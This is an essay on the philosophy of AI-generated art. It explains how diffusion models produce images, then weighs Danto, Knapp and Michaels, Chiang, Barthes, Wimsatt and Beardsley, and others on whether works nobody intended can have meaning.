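# Whether generated art lacks intention, and what that means for interpreting it

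## Generated art and the meanings of "intention"

Generated art is pictures, music or text whose details come from a system, without a person choosing each one. The system can be almost any procedure that runs by itself once started, such as dice that pick the next bar of a minuet, tape loops of different lengths, written instructions for covering a wall with lines, or a computer program. Composers were publishing dice games in the eighteenth century, and artists were exhibiting computer drawings by 1965. People now make more of it, with less effort. An AI generator, meaning a trained model that makes images, music or text, usually needs only a written request (a "prompt"). According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with its products alone.

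Critics disagree about what generated works mean, or whether they mean anything, in good part because they use the word "intention" for different things. For example, a guide for programmers from OpenAI gives as its sample request an image of a gray tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf". Suppose someone sends the resulting picture to a friend whose own gray cat died last month. The otter's eyes are half shut, and the cat's chin rests on its shoulder. The friend is moved and asks whether the picture is about comfort, or about two animals that would normally keep apart. It's hard to know who could answer, because the person who typed the request wrote nothing about comfort and nobody decided that the otter's eyes should be half shut.

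### How the picture comes about

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a very large collection of pictures with captions, spoil each picture with random noise, and have a neural network (a program with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights) predict the noise. After each guess the training program adjusts the weights so that the next guess will be a little better. The method became prominent with Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who trained on this loss, the number that training tries to make small:

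$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\varepsilon}\left[\left\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\;t\right)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, as a list of pixel values, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise, one random number per pixel value. The step number $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000 in their experiments and measures how far the spoiling has gone. As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the expression in the inner brackets is a blend of picture and noise in which the picture gradually disappears. By the last step, the picture's pixel values are scaled to less than 1% of their original size. The network's estimate of the noise is $\varepsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The double bars with the small 2 add up the squared errors over all pixel values, and $\mathbb{E}$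 takes the average over random choices of picture, step and noise.

Ho and colleagues' model did not use captions. A text-to-image model also takes the caption as input, but its training is otherwise much the same. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this noise-prediction loss widely used, and shows that a network can equivalently predict the clean picture.

The network can't recover the exact noise from one noisy picture, because many different pictures could have produced it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the best the network can do under this loss is predict the average of the possibilities. If it is given gray fuzz and a caption about an otter, its prediction leans toward what pictures with such captions tend to have in common. The loss has no term for what a picture should convey, except to the extent that the caption writers put that into words.

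To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise. The network predicts the noise in it, and the program removes part of that predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats the process until the picture is finished. The network receives the prompt at every step. Many systems also strengthen the prompt's influence by making two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerating the difference. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. So the weights, the prompt and the random numbers fully explain the otter's half-shut eyes.

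Music generators differ mostly in what they work on. *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that sound can be turned into a spectrogram, a picture that plots pitch against time. A diffusion model can then denoise it like any other image. Other music models turn sound into a string of short codes and predict each code from the ones before, roughly as a chatbot's language model predicts the next word. These models generate music from beginning to end, while a diffusion model works on a whole stretch at once.

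### What current image models do before and after drawing

*Show, Don't Tell* (2026) describes earlier generators as primarily "text-to-pixel mapping systems", and the account so far fits them well. Current products do more. In OpenAI's tool, a language model first rewrites the request. In the company's own example, the rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the original sentence had left open, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is "warm, heartwarming". If the picture's tenderness moved the friend, some of it came from this rewriting.

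Google's image models also go through a "thinking" stage, in which, according to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, they produce interim "thought images" to refine the composition. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that ChatGPT Images 2.0 plans the composition before generating any pixels, and that its thinking mode verifies the output afterwards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a different sort of check, in which one model screens requests against the company's policies and another inspects the finished image and can block it. This check covers violence, sexual content and so on, but not whether the picture expresses what somebody wanted to say.

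How much the planning helps depends on the model. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026) reports a comparison on 200 tasks, scored from 0 to 100. Reasoning in text before drawing raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview by 7.4 points, and two rounds of looking at the image and revising it raised the score by 9.4. For another model, BAGEL, reasoning first raised the score by 6.1 points, but two rounds of revision lowered it by 3.2.

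Chu and colleagues tested which part of such a system does the reasoning. They gave generators a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box. The image model Qwen-Image-2.1 got none right by itself and 86% right when a language model rewrote the prompt first. When the researchers deleted only the answer from the rewritten prompt, the score went back to 0%, so the image model was rendering what the language model had already worked out. This may reflect how the model was trained more than any limit of working in images, since small models that the same researchers trained purely on pixels did learn to work out answers on the canvas. The test also used tasks with right answers, such as sums and facts, so it's only suggestive about mood or composition. Still, it fits the otter example, where the word "heartwarming" appeared in text before there was any picture. Whether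 such planning amounts to having an aim is disputed.

### Aboutness, aims, and aims of different sizes

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something. A belief that it's raining is about rain, a fear of dogs is about dogs, and a street map is about a town. An intention is an agent's aim or plan to do something, such as to make a picture sad. Every intention has intentionality, because it is about what the agent aims to do, but a fear of dogs has intentionality without being an intention.

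Writers on AI art often slide from one word to the other. The ethicist Kraaijeveld (2024), in *AI-generated art and fiction*, writes that intentionality is widely thought necessary for art to have meaning, and then argues from what people intend. The slide matters, because the picture of the cat and the otter clearly has aboutness in the everyday sense. It's a picture of a cat and an otter, and anyone can check it against the request. Perhaps it borrows its aboutness from the people who wrote the captions and the prompt, but so does the map borrow from its surveyor. (Whether anything inside the model is about otters is a harder question.)

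A categorial intention is the intention that a thing be a work of a certain kind, such as a painting or a poem. A semantic intention is the intention that a work, or some detail in it, mean something in particular. Both are absent in Kraaijeveld's example of someone who accidentally spills paint on a sidewalk, making a beautiful splash. Nobody intended the splash as art, so there seems to be no reason to count it as an artwork, and nobody intended it to mean anything, so it has no meaning beyond what passers-by ascribe to it. Either intention can also occur without the other. A painter can set out to make an abstract painting without wanting it to say anything in particular. Someone who leaves a partner's muddy boots on the partner's pillow means something particular by it but doesn't intend to make a sculpture.

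Intention can also mean having a reason for each detail. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that intention isn't only a private event in the mind, since it shows in what people do and in the reasons they can give. *Interpreting AI-Generated Art* (Cascales, 2023) illustrates the point with an excuse nobody would accept, "I didn't shoot; it was just that my fingers moved." Unlike a tic or spasm, an action comes with an answer to the question "why?", and the same question can be asked of details in a picture. A painter asked why the otter's eyes are half shut may well say that it had to look safe. For the generated picture, the only answer is a causal one about weights, prompt and noise. The contrast isn't total, because painters often have no answer to such questions, and no one plans the path of every bristle.

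The picture's subject was intended, since a person asked for a cat hugging an otter and got one. Probably nobody intended it to be art, at least in the original case, where the aim was to show programmers how to call a tool and save the result as "otter.png". Nobody chose the half-shut eyes. The warmth is harder to classify, because the person didn't ask for it but a language model wrote it into the prompt. Engineers had built that rewriting step "for improved performance", which is an aim about pictures in general and hardly a message about comfort in this one. Critics could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the picture lacks intention.

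### What a work means and what someone reads into it

The friend's question also confuses meaning with interpretation. Kraaijeveld separates the two, and says that anything can have meaning in the interpretative sense as long as somebody ascribes a meaning to it, whether or not it is meaningful as such. The friend sees loss and comfort in the picture because of a cat that died, and might have seen the same in a cloud of the right shape. Saying that the picture itself means comfort is a stronger claim, because it implies that a person who took it for a joke about predators would be wrong. Asking whether an interpretation could be wrong is a fair rough test of which claim somebody is making.

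Some readings of a generated picture don't depend on a viewer's private history but don't match anyone's intention either. Most people who have seen many pictures of animals, for example, will see contentment in a generated animal's half-shut eyes. Someone who saw rage there would seem to have misread the picture, even though no one chose the eyes or meant anything by them. Theories of interpretation differ over how to treat such readings.

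### Danto's red squares

The best-known argument for looking beyond a picture's appearance, to things like its maker's intention, comes from the American philosopher and critic Arthur Danto. In 1964, at the Stable Gallery in New York, Danto saw Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes*, which looked just like the cartons that the soap pads came in. Looking harder wouldn't reveal why Warhol's boxes were art and the cartons were packaging.

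Danto's book *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981) opens, as Cascales recounts, with nine red squares that look the same. One is a painting of the Israelites crossing the Red Sea, set after they have crossed and the Egyptians have drowned. Another, *Red Square*, is a view of Moscow. Linne (2021), in *Can the outputs of AI systems qualify as artworks?*, mentions two more, one from the workshop of the Renaissance painter Giorgione and one a mere thing that nobody meant as an artwork. The Red Sea painting is about an absence and is rather funny, the view of Moscow is about a place, and the mere thing isn't about anything. Since the squares look alike, these differences must come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is what the makers intended.

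Danto concluded from cases like these that a work of art has to be about something and has to embody that meaning in its material form. On this theory, the viewer has an active role, because an object becomes an artwork only under an interpretation. But the interpretation has to fit what the artist meant, so it can be wrong.

The squares are strong evidence that a work's appearance alone doesn't determine its meaning. But they don't show that intention determines the rest, because they also differ in title, date, history and what a gallery tells its visitors. Linne accepts that intentions distinguish the squares but still concludes that AI works need what she calls the "expressive stance", in which a work's intentionality comes from interpreting it as an expression. Cascales, who draws on the same philosopher, thinks viewers who interpret a machine's output this way are projecting onto the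 program an intention it doesn't have.

Suppose we add one more square to Danto's set. Someone asks an AI generator for the Israelites crossing the Red Sea, expecting waves and a crowd, but a fault produces an even field of red. It looks exactly like the painting with the joke in it, but no person made the joke. A visitor laughs and says that they must have crossed already. Has the visitor understood the picture, or made something up? One could say that this reading is as good as any reading of any picture, look for a meaning in the intentions of the people who built the generator, wrote the prompt and decided to keep the result, or even credit the system with an aim of its own. The bluntest answer is that the visitor made the meaning up, because the picture had none.

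## The view that a work nobody meant has no meaning

The standard argument for this view, from Knapp and Michaels's *Against Theory* (1982), is about a poem. *Against Theory* argues that a text's meaning and its author's intention are the same thing. The two American literary critics used "theory" to mean any attempt to govern the reading of particular texts with a general account of interpretation. They thought that both those who relied on the author's intention and those who rejected it had wrongly treated meaning and intention as separable.

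Knapp and Michaels first criticized the critic E. D. Hirsch, who held that a text means what its author meant but also advised critics to look for the intention as a way of finding the meaning. Hirsch's example was the sentence "My car ran out of gas," which could in principle report that a Pullman car shot out of a cloud of argon. Hirsch thought the words stay indeterminate until the reader adds a speaker. Knapp and Michaels replied that anyone who takes the words for a sentence has already assumed a speaker. In their view, learning that the speaker has a Ford adds information about an intention that was there from the start.

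### The poem on the beach

Someone walking on a beach notices squiggles in the sand, steps back, and finds that they spell out the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal." The walker can understand the words and notice the rhymes without a thought about who wrote them, so this looks like meaning without intention. Then a wave washes up and draws back, and there is a second stanza below the first. Now the walker wants an explanation. Maybe the sea is alive and holds pantheist views, or Wordsworth's ghost lives in the surf, or the water left these shapes by some freak of erosion. From there the argument goes like this:

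1. Every explanation of the marks falls into one of two groups. Either an agent capable of intentions made them (the living sea, the ghost), or they are the accidental result of a mechanical process.
2. If they are an accident, they aren't words. They only resemble words.
3. Marks that aren't words have no meaning, so the accidental poem isn't a case of meaning without intention after all.
4. The walker who read the first stanza without thinking of an author had in fact assumed one, say somebody with a stick, and noticed the assumption only when the second wave made it hard to keep.
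5. So there is no meaning without intention. Nobody can work from one to the other, because to have one is already to have both.

Knapp and Michaels then have a submarine surface offshore. People in lab coats climb out, and one of them looks at the beach through binoculars and shouts that it worked and they should try it again. The walker will probably go back to treating the marks as a poem because there is new evidence of an author, not because the walker's theory of language has changed.

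The argument depends mostly on the claim that accidental marks aren't words, which Knapp and Michaels mainly treat as obvious. They also move quickly from the claim that meaning always needs an intention to the claim that the two are identical. Two things can always occur together without being identical, like the heads and tails of a coin. Someone could accept that all meaning needs an intention somewhere and still think that a speaker can mean one thing while the words mean another, as when a tired dinner guest asks for the salt but wants the pepper. Knapp and Michaels reject this. The philosopher John Searle had written that in serious literal speech there need be no gulf between an intention and its expression, and they answer that there can be no gulf in any kind of speech. This seems to imply that the guest's sentence was about pepper, which is hard to accept.

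### From waves to chatbots

In *Against Theory*, Knapp and Michaels wrote that if there is no such thing as intentionless language, "the only real issue is whether ...", and added that their beach example doesn't help decide this. So their argument alone doesn't show that a chatbot's sentences are meaningless. That conclusion also requires the premise that chatbots lack intentions.

Siraganian's *Against Theory, now with bots!*, written before ChatGPT existed and with Siri and Alexa in view, answers two legal scholars, Ronald Collins and David Skover. They want the US Constitution to protect "intentionless free speech" by machines because the people who receive it find it meaningful. Collins and Skover replaced the poem on the beach with a peace sign, which the tide leaves in the sand at a time of political unrest, and asked whether its meaning really depends on who or what made it. Siraganian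 replies that a simple icon makes the accident easier to imagine but changes nothing else. If somebody made the sign in order to communicate, it expresses an intention. If erosion made it, Anscombe's question "why?", a request for a reason rather than a cause, doesn't apply. People can mistake one for the other, but that doesn't change what it is. Siraganian found the question of whether computers are capable of intentions as hard as it had been in 1982, "although it seems the answer is still no."

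Siraganian also borrows an example from the critic Stanley Fish, who once argued that readers make meaning but later changed sides. A rock seems to have the word "help" carved into it, but the marks turn out to be erosion. Fish says you then lose all interest in interpreting them. That seems right about the rock, since nobody would keep searching for a lost hiker, but it's less clear about the poem. The literary scholar Toril Moi objects that we immediately recognize the words in the sand as words, and asks how anyone could turn them back into mere marks. Siraganian answers that by reading them Moi has already treated them as intentional, whatever Moi believes. This reply makes the thesis hard to test, because anyone who reads an authorless text can be said to have assumed an author.

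Half a year after ChatGPT's release, Critical Inquiry's *Again Theory* (2023), an online forum on language models to which Siraganian contributed, took the beach example as its starting point. According to Katz's *Presence in Language Learning Models* (2023), Knapp and Michaels's position implies that what ChatGPT produces isn't really text, and that people who take it to mean something are under a delusion, though perhaps a pleasant and harmless one.

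The most careful defense of this conclusion for language models is *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). It argues that words have their ordinary literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever uses them has certain intentions, at least implicit ones, and that language models can't have these intentions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. According to the paper, there is no fact of the matter about whether "bat" here refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Readers choose the animal because this makes the answer relevant and true. In effect, they pretend that a competent English speaker wrote the answer, and the paper calls the resulting meaning "ersatz". They can still learn something about bats. The idea would also cover the visitor who laughed at the accidental red picture and said that the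 Israelites must have crossed already. The visitor would have been pretending, perhaps without noticing, that a painter had made a joke.

### Wanting to say something

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reaches a similar conclusion by a shorter route in "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art," an essay that *The New Yorker* published in 2024. Language is for communicating, and communicating takes somebody who wants to get something across. A dog can let you know that it's happy to see you, and so can a baby who hasn't learned to talk. ChatGPT can produce the sentence "I'm happy to see you," but it isn't happy to see anyone and wants nothing, so Chiang concludes that it isn't using language. (The essay also argues from the number of choices that go into a work, which bears more on the people who write prompts.)

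In talks in 2025, Chiang described art as concentrated intention. This makes intention a matter of degree, so a picture could have some intention in it but too little to be art. That seems to fit the cat and the otter, where somebody intended the animals, the hug and a scarf and left the rest open.

Chiang's argument is more modest than Knapp and Michaels's, and I think more convincing for that reason, though it also proves less.

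On this view, nobody is telling you anything unless somebody wants to, even if the sentence in front of you is perfectly good English. The view is strongest for sincere speech. Chiang points out that "I'm sorry" is an unremarkable string of text that people have said countless times, but that a sincere apology is still valuable because of who is saying it.

A song or a painting can put its audience in touch with another person for whom something was at stake. Many people miss something like this in generated art, even when they enjoy it. When a fan sent the songwriter Nick Cave lyrics that ChatGPT had written "in the style of Nick Cave," he answered in January 2023 that songs come out of suffering and that data doesn't suffer.

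Suther's *The Dead End of Intentionalism*, an essay about literary criticism rather than AI, gives a reason to think that stakes and intention belong together. Suther contrasts a plant that withers, which has failed at something, with iron that rusts, which has only changed. Suther infers that ends begin with living things, whose parts work to keep the whole going and can fail at it. If that's right, a program with no life to maintain has no ends of its own. Suther is answering the critic Pawel Kaczmarski, who thinks that growth and reproduction are just chains of causes, and that an eye has a function only because its owner wants to see with it.

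Meaning and contact with a mind can each occur without the other. A hand stencil on a cave wall puts visitors in touch with somebody from tens of thousands of years ago, though no one knows what it meant, if it meant anything. A parking sign is perfectly clear but gives most readers little contact with whoever wrote it. People also write with little of themselves at stake. Katz's example is a student essay that professes great interest in its topic. The interest may be real, or the student may have learned that teachers reward it, and a reader can't tell which. So a listener who learns that a moving song came from an AI generator may have lost a person they thought they had met. That loss is real, but it doesn't show that the song was meaningless.

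### Words without a speaker

Philosophers of language usually separate what a speaker means from what the words mean. Say a "wet floor" sign falls off a cleaner's cart and lands upright on a dry floor. Nobody is warning anybody, but the words still mean that the floor is wet, and a person who took them to mean something else would have misread the sign. An intentionalist can answer that the manufacturer meant the sign as a warning. That answer doesn't work for the many sentences language models produce that no person has ever written.

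Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that sentences produced by language models have meaning. Grindrod agrees that an ant whose trail happens to spell a sentence hasn't used the sentence. But a language model's words belong to a language that existed before the model did, and on some theories of linguistic meaning this may be enough, even if nothing in the model amounts to a mental state. In Gareth Evans's account of names, people who know the bearer of a name sustain the practice of using it, and other people can use the name because they do. Grindrod thinks a model can use names as the second group does but can't sustain a naming practice itself. Ruth Millikan compares words to organs. Hearts are for pumping because pumping is why hearts have persisted, and a word means what it does because of the job that led people to keep repeating it.

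This shows a weakness in the comparison with the beach, since the waves had no connection with Wordsworth or English. If the ocean had been trained on several trillion words of human writing, the walker might reasonably feel less sure that the poem was an accident. Knapp and Michaels allow for an agent with intentions or an accidental likeness, and a language model doesn't fit either category well. It is a mechanical process, but its output resembles language because people used words to mean things and engineers adjusted the model's weights until its output resembled what those people wrote.

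*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* offers several replies. One is that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning, although the copier intends nothing, only because the machine preserves what Carson wrote. A photograph of the ant's trail means no more than the trail did, and a language model isn't a copier anyway. Another reply draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to use it for a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. The paper argues that language models can't meet it either, even implicitly. It is answering Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who defend the models. They think the intention would have to be very slight, little more than an intention to take part in a community's language, and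 see no clear argument that models can't have it.

The paper also objects that a language model has just one vector (a list of numbers) for a name like "Muhammad," which millions of people share. If a famous boxer is the main cause of that vector, then a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This isn't very convincing because, as Grindrod explains, a transformer, the design behind current language models, starts with one vector per word but then adjusts it to the surrounding words, so "bank" can have different vectors in sentences about rivers and sentences about money. The paper's more basic objection is harder to answer. Most effects don't represent their causes, so a causal link between people's words and the output doesn't automatically give the output those words' meaning.

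In practice the disagreement about "bat" is small, since everyone agrees that a reader who thinks of sports equipment has made a mistake. The paper calls that reading a bad bet for anyone who wants to learn something, but not strictly a misunderstanding. With a poem, though, there may be no comparable fact to learn. Critics have long disagreed over whether Wordsworth's second stanza is desolate or consoling. The English language settles what "rocks" and "trees" mean but not this question, and if the waves wrote the poem, there are no other writings by its author that might help. The beach example therefore seems to show that an accidental poem has no speaker's meaning, not that its words mean nothing. But much of what people argue about in poetry may be lost without a speaker.

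### How much counts as intention

In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, written for the Critical Inquiry forum, Underwood (2023) takes the success of language models as support for the idea that meaning is collective, which goes back to twentieth-century theorists such as Ferdinand de Saussure and Roland Barthes. The models imitate a huge body of writing, not an individual mind. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of the models, had called this imitation misdirected effort because it wasn't grounded in anyone's intent to communicate, but it went on to work remarkably well.

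Knapp and Michaels could accept all of this and say that the resemblance to language has become very close. Underwood also reports that GPT-3 simply continued whatever text it received, and that models perform better when their developers train them to treat the prompt as an instruction from somebody else. Underwood concludes that even a language model has to make inferences about speakers and intentions, which fits Knapp and Michaels's view fairly well. Bajohr (2023), another contributor to the forum, takes a middle position in a separate article and credits these systems with "dumb meaning," which may not be meaning proper but is "far more than mere syntax."

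Katz is willing to grant that meaning and intention are identical, but questions how much this helps with interpretation. A teacher may see that a student used academic-sounding commonplaces, overlooked some left over from high school, and patched the gaps. That could well be the best available reading of the essay, yet the student wouldn't recognize it as anything they intended. Katz thinks Knapp and Michaels could account for this case, because they strictly require only that a speaker intends to speak. But such a minimal intention does little to help a reader interpret the text. Katz would rather start from the fact that people write to be read and taken up by others, and ask how generated text can fit into that shared activity.

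The debate resumed in the online journal nonsite.org after Michaels published an essay there in December 2025 on books by Suther and the literary scholar Timothy Bewes. In *What if?*, Bewes replies that intentions contribute to a work's meaning but don't determine it. One example is Toni Morrison's *Playing in the Dark*, where she finds the history of African Americans in works by Edgar Allan Poe, Willa Cather and Ernest Hemingway, whatever those writers intended. As Bewes reports it, Michaels's position is that we can't be supposed to see something the author doesn't mean us to see, and that every critic who reads a work is already dealing with its author's intention. Bewes suspects that Michaels can maintain this only by letting "intention" cover nearly everything a good critic might find. Nicholas Brown, a critic sympathetic to Michaels, says that intention needn't be an event in the artist's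 mind, and that the work's "immanent purposiveness" would count.

Morrison's readings of Poe and Hemingway do little to show that generated art has meaning, because both writers certainly meant something, and the meanings they didn't intend may depend on the ones they did. The loose use of "intention" is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply *Against Theory* to AI generators. If an intention is a plan in somebody's head, ordinary novels seem to be full of meanings that nobody intended. If it only requires purposiveness in the work, a picture in which the otter's half-shut eyes and the cat's resting chin both add to the tenderness would seem to have intention. Siraganian uses Anscombe to take a position between these, on which intention requires an agent who could give reasons, and neither a private plan nor a well-organized surface can substitute for one. The remaining question is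 whether there is such an agent behind the picture.

Suther agrees with Michaels that nobody can read without reading for intention, but thinks Michaels leaves no room for failure. In Michaels's view, a person whose joke falls flat has still done what they intended, which was to tell a joke. Suther objects that meaning to tell a joke includes meaning to be funny, so the intention has partly failed. This also matters for criticism. A reviewer can say that a painter tried for tenderness and ended up with sentimentality, but if nobody meant the picture to be tender, the reviewer can only say that it's sentimental.

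### Pictures and music without words

Words depend unusually heavily on use. The letters c-a-t don't resemble a cat, so if nobody is using them, it's tempting to say that only a shape is left. Pictures, however, work largely by likeness. If waves left a perfect drawing of a cat in the sand, a walker who attributed it to erosion could still see the cat, and calling the likeness accidental would take away less than it would with a word.

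Intentionalists can answer with an argument from the philosopher Richard Wollheim, who pointed out that people can see many things in a picture and held that the artist's intention settles which of them it depicts. Without that intention, the marks in the sand might look like a cat but not be a picture of one. For the cat and the otter, however, the request helps settle what is depicted, and so do the captions that tied the word "otter" to pictures of otters during training.

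Symbols in pictures work more like words. A gold disk behind a head means a saint because painters used it that way for centuries. If an AI generator puts a pale circle behind a woman's head and the prompt didn't mention one, the circle could be a halo or a lamp, and it's hard to say what would make it one or the other. The word "bat" is ambiguous in the same way, but here the viewer has no context like the question about flying mammals to help them choose.

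Music without words has even less in common with sentences. Peter Kivy, a philosopher of music, compared sad music to the face of a St. Bernard, which looks sad whatever the dog is feeling. If slow tunes in a minor key sound sad in that way, a generated one does too, and a listener who hears it as sad isn't mistaken. Some melodies are symbols, however. Composers have often quoted the *Dies irae*, a medieval chant from the Mass for the dead, to bring death to mind. If its opening notes appeared in a generated track, they would raise the same doubt as the pale circle.

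The argument from the beach is therefore weaker when applied to the otter's contented face or a sad tune than when applied to the even field of red. The red field doesn't look like the Israelites or the sea, and no convention makes plain red mean that everyone has already crossed. If no painter meant the joke, little besides the visitor's own interpretation supports it.

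## The view that viewers can supply the meaning

Many critics would say that a viewer's own interpretation is enough to give a work meaning. Literary critics argued long before AI generators existed that a work's meaning doesn't depend on what its maker intended, and several writers on generated art now borrow their arguments. These critics disagree about what replaces the maker's intention. Some think the meaning is in the work itself and depends on conventions that the public shares, while others think it arises as people read. A third group wants readers to treat the work as if it had an author, even when it had none.

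One picture can show how much these views differ. Someone types "a kitchen at dawn" into an AI generator and gets gray light falling through a window onto a table with two cups. The only chair is empty and pushed back from the table. A viewer thinks that somebody has died, though the person who typed the prompt didn't ask for a chair and, to keep the case simple, no language model wrote one into the prompt either.

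Actual intentionalism, the view that meaning depends on what the maker actually intended, has little to offer this viewer. Vlaad (2026), in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis at Queen's University in Canada, distinguishes several versions of it. On the extreme version, intention determines meaning even when it conflicts with the words, so a dinner guest who says "salt" and means pepper has asked for pepper. On modest versions, intention counts only where it agrees with linguistic convention. Where they conflict, that part of the text is meaningless on one modest version, while another can fall back on convention. A painter who included the chair in memory of a parent would probably satisfy all of these versions. Nobody intended anything by the chair in the generated picture, so it means nothing unless convention gives it a meaning.

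The viewer can still be moved. The philosopher William Irwin, whom Vlaad discusses, makes much the same distinction as Kraaijeveld and uses "significance" for any interpretation of a text that goes beyond what its author intended. The thought of a death would be part of the chair's significance. Vlaad objects that if a text has only one significance, it makes more sense to call that its meaning. The objection works better for the plot of a novel than for a chair, which could suggest several things.

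### Meaning in the work and in public conventions

*The Intentional Fallacy* (Wimsatt and Beardsley, 1946) argued that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work's success. If the poet succeeded, the poem already shows what they were trying to do, but if the poet failed, the poem is poor evidence of it, and the critic has to look elsewhere for an intention the poem doesn't carry out. The paper compared judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine: "One demands that it work."

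Wimsatt and Beardsley held that a poem belongs to the public because language does. They therefore sorted the evidence for a poem's meaning into three kinds. Internal evidence comes from the poem's words and grammar, from dictionaries and from the literature that dictionaries draw on, so anyone can check it. External evidence, such as a letter or a diary, reveals why the poet wrote the poem, "to what lady, while sitting on what lawn." Intermediate evidence concerns the author's character and the special meanings that words had for the author or the author's circle. They relied mainly on internal evidence and used intermediate evidence in moderation, though they admitted that the kinds shade into one another.

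Viewers have a fair amount of public evidence about what the chair means. Empty chairs have long stood for absent people. After Charles Dickens died in 1870, the artist Luke Fildes drew the novelist's study with nobody in it and called the picture *The Empty Chair*. The two cups in the kitchen and the pushed-back position of the chair are also evidence. If the picture showed six empty chairs tucked under the table, hardly anyone would think of a death. On this view, the chair means that somebody is absent, and the picture leaves open whether that person has died or gone to work.

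Wimsatt and Beardsley, however, assumed that a work has a maker. One of their premises was that a poem doesn't come into existence by accident, since its words come "out of a head, not out of a hat." They accepted a designing mind as the cause of a poem and denied only that the design was the standard for judging it. Yet some of their confidence in poems seems to rest on that cause. Poetry succeeds, they wrote, because nearly everything in it is relevant and the poet has excluded the rest, "like lumps from pudding." Nobody removed the irrelevant details from the picture of the kitchen, so the chair could be one. A defender can reply that viewers judge relevance by looking at the picture, and that if the chair, the cups and the gray light work together, it doesn't matter how they got there. This is a good reply for pictures whose parts do work together, but viewers can't assume beforehand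 that the parts of a generated picture will.

The public-conventions view also raises the question of who the public is. Patterson (1990), in *Intention*, accuses Wimsatt and Beardsley of claiming that only critics may judge poems, at a time when English literature was becoming an academic profession. A viewer who doesn't know that an empty chair can be a sign of mourning may see only furniture. On the public-conventions view, that viewer has missed something, and the people who already know the conventions are usually the ones who decide this.

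### Meaning that arises in reading

In "The Death of the Author" (1967), the French critic Roland Barthes went further than Wimsatt and Beardsley, who still thought that critics could get a poem right. Barthes argued that giving a text an author limits it, and that once the author is gone, claiming to decipher the text becomes futile. In another essay he described the passages that make up a text as anonymous and untraceable, "quotations without inverted commas." That description fits the chair well, because it descends from many chairs in captioned pictures, and nobody could now identify any of them as its source. Also in 1967, the Italian novelist Italo Calvino told an audience that writers were already writing machines, and that a mechanical device could replace him perfectly well.

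Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026), in *The question of AI authorship*, apply these ideas to language models. They suggest that the AI author is already dead in Barthes's sense, because no consciousness originated the text. They also draw on Umberto Eco's *The Open Work* (1962). Eco held that each person who takes in a work refashions it from their own perspective, and that a work gains aesthetic validity "precisely in proportion to the number of different perspectives" from which people can view and understand it. Duman and colleagues think machine text may be even more radically open than human writing, since it "compels the reader to supply interpretive coherence."

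On this account, the chair has no single meaning for viewers to find. A widow may see a death in it and a baker may see somebody who has left for the early shift, and neither interpretation makes the other wrong.

Eco's idea of openness had limits, though. In the passage that Duman and colleagues quote, he refers to an "original composition devised by the author" and says that different readings enrich the work without damaging its essence. The number of possible perspectives can't be all that matters, because a blank wall allows more of them than most paintings do. So a text that leaves more of the coherence to the reader may be more open, or it may just contain less.

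Barthes is also an awkward ally for this view. *Data Prior to Language* notes that he elsewhere defended the human writer as the person who first arranged a text's materials, though not as the authority on its meaning. It adds that in *Writing Degree Zero*, clichés are there for writers to resist, and what a writer refuses matters as much as what the writer chooses. An AI generator learns which elements usually appear together, so it doesn't obviously fit this description.

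According to the review *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, the scholar Leif Weatherby, like Underwood, thinks that language models bear out theorists such as Barthes. But in *Language Machines*, Weatherby also holds that although a model can write poetry, only a person can write a poem, because a poem "unites poetry with an intention."

Vlaad objects to Barthes's view because readers can be mistaken about what a text means. If every reader's interpretation is accepted, it may be more accurate to say that the text has only interpretations and no meaning. Barthes might not have minded that conclusion, but someone who wants to show that the kitchen picture is meaningful needs more than viewers' interpretations. Knapp and Michaels could agree that people have all sorts of thoughts while looking at accidental marks and still deny that the marks mean anything.

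### Reading as if there were an author

Many people find it hard to look at a picture without wondering what somebody was trying to do, and hypothetical intentionalism builds on this habit. In the version that the American philosopher Jerrold Levinson defends, a work's meaning is an informed audience's best hypothesis about what its actual author intended, whether or not that hypothesis is true. For example, a novel's ending is hopeful if all the evidence suggests that the novelist meant it to be, even if the novelist privately meant it as a sneer.

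This version works poorly for the kitchen picture. A well-informed audience would know that the picture came from a four-word request, and its best guess would be that the person who typed it wanted a kitchen and had no thoughts about a chair. Knowing more about the picture's origin therefore removes the meaning. Vlaad rejects Levinson's version for generated texts because they have no author for the audience to guess about.

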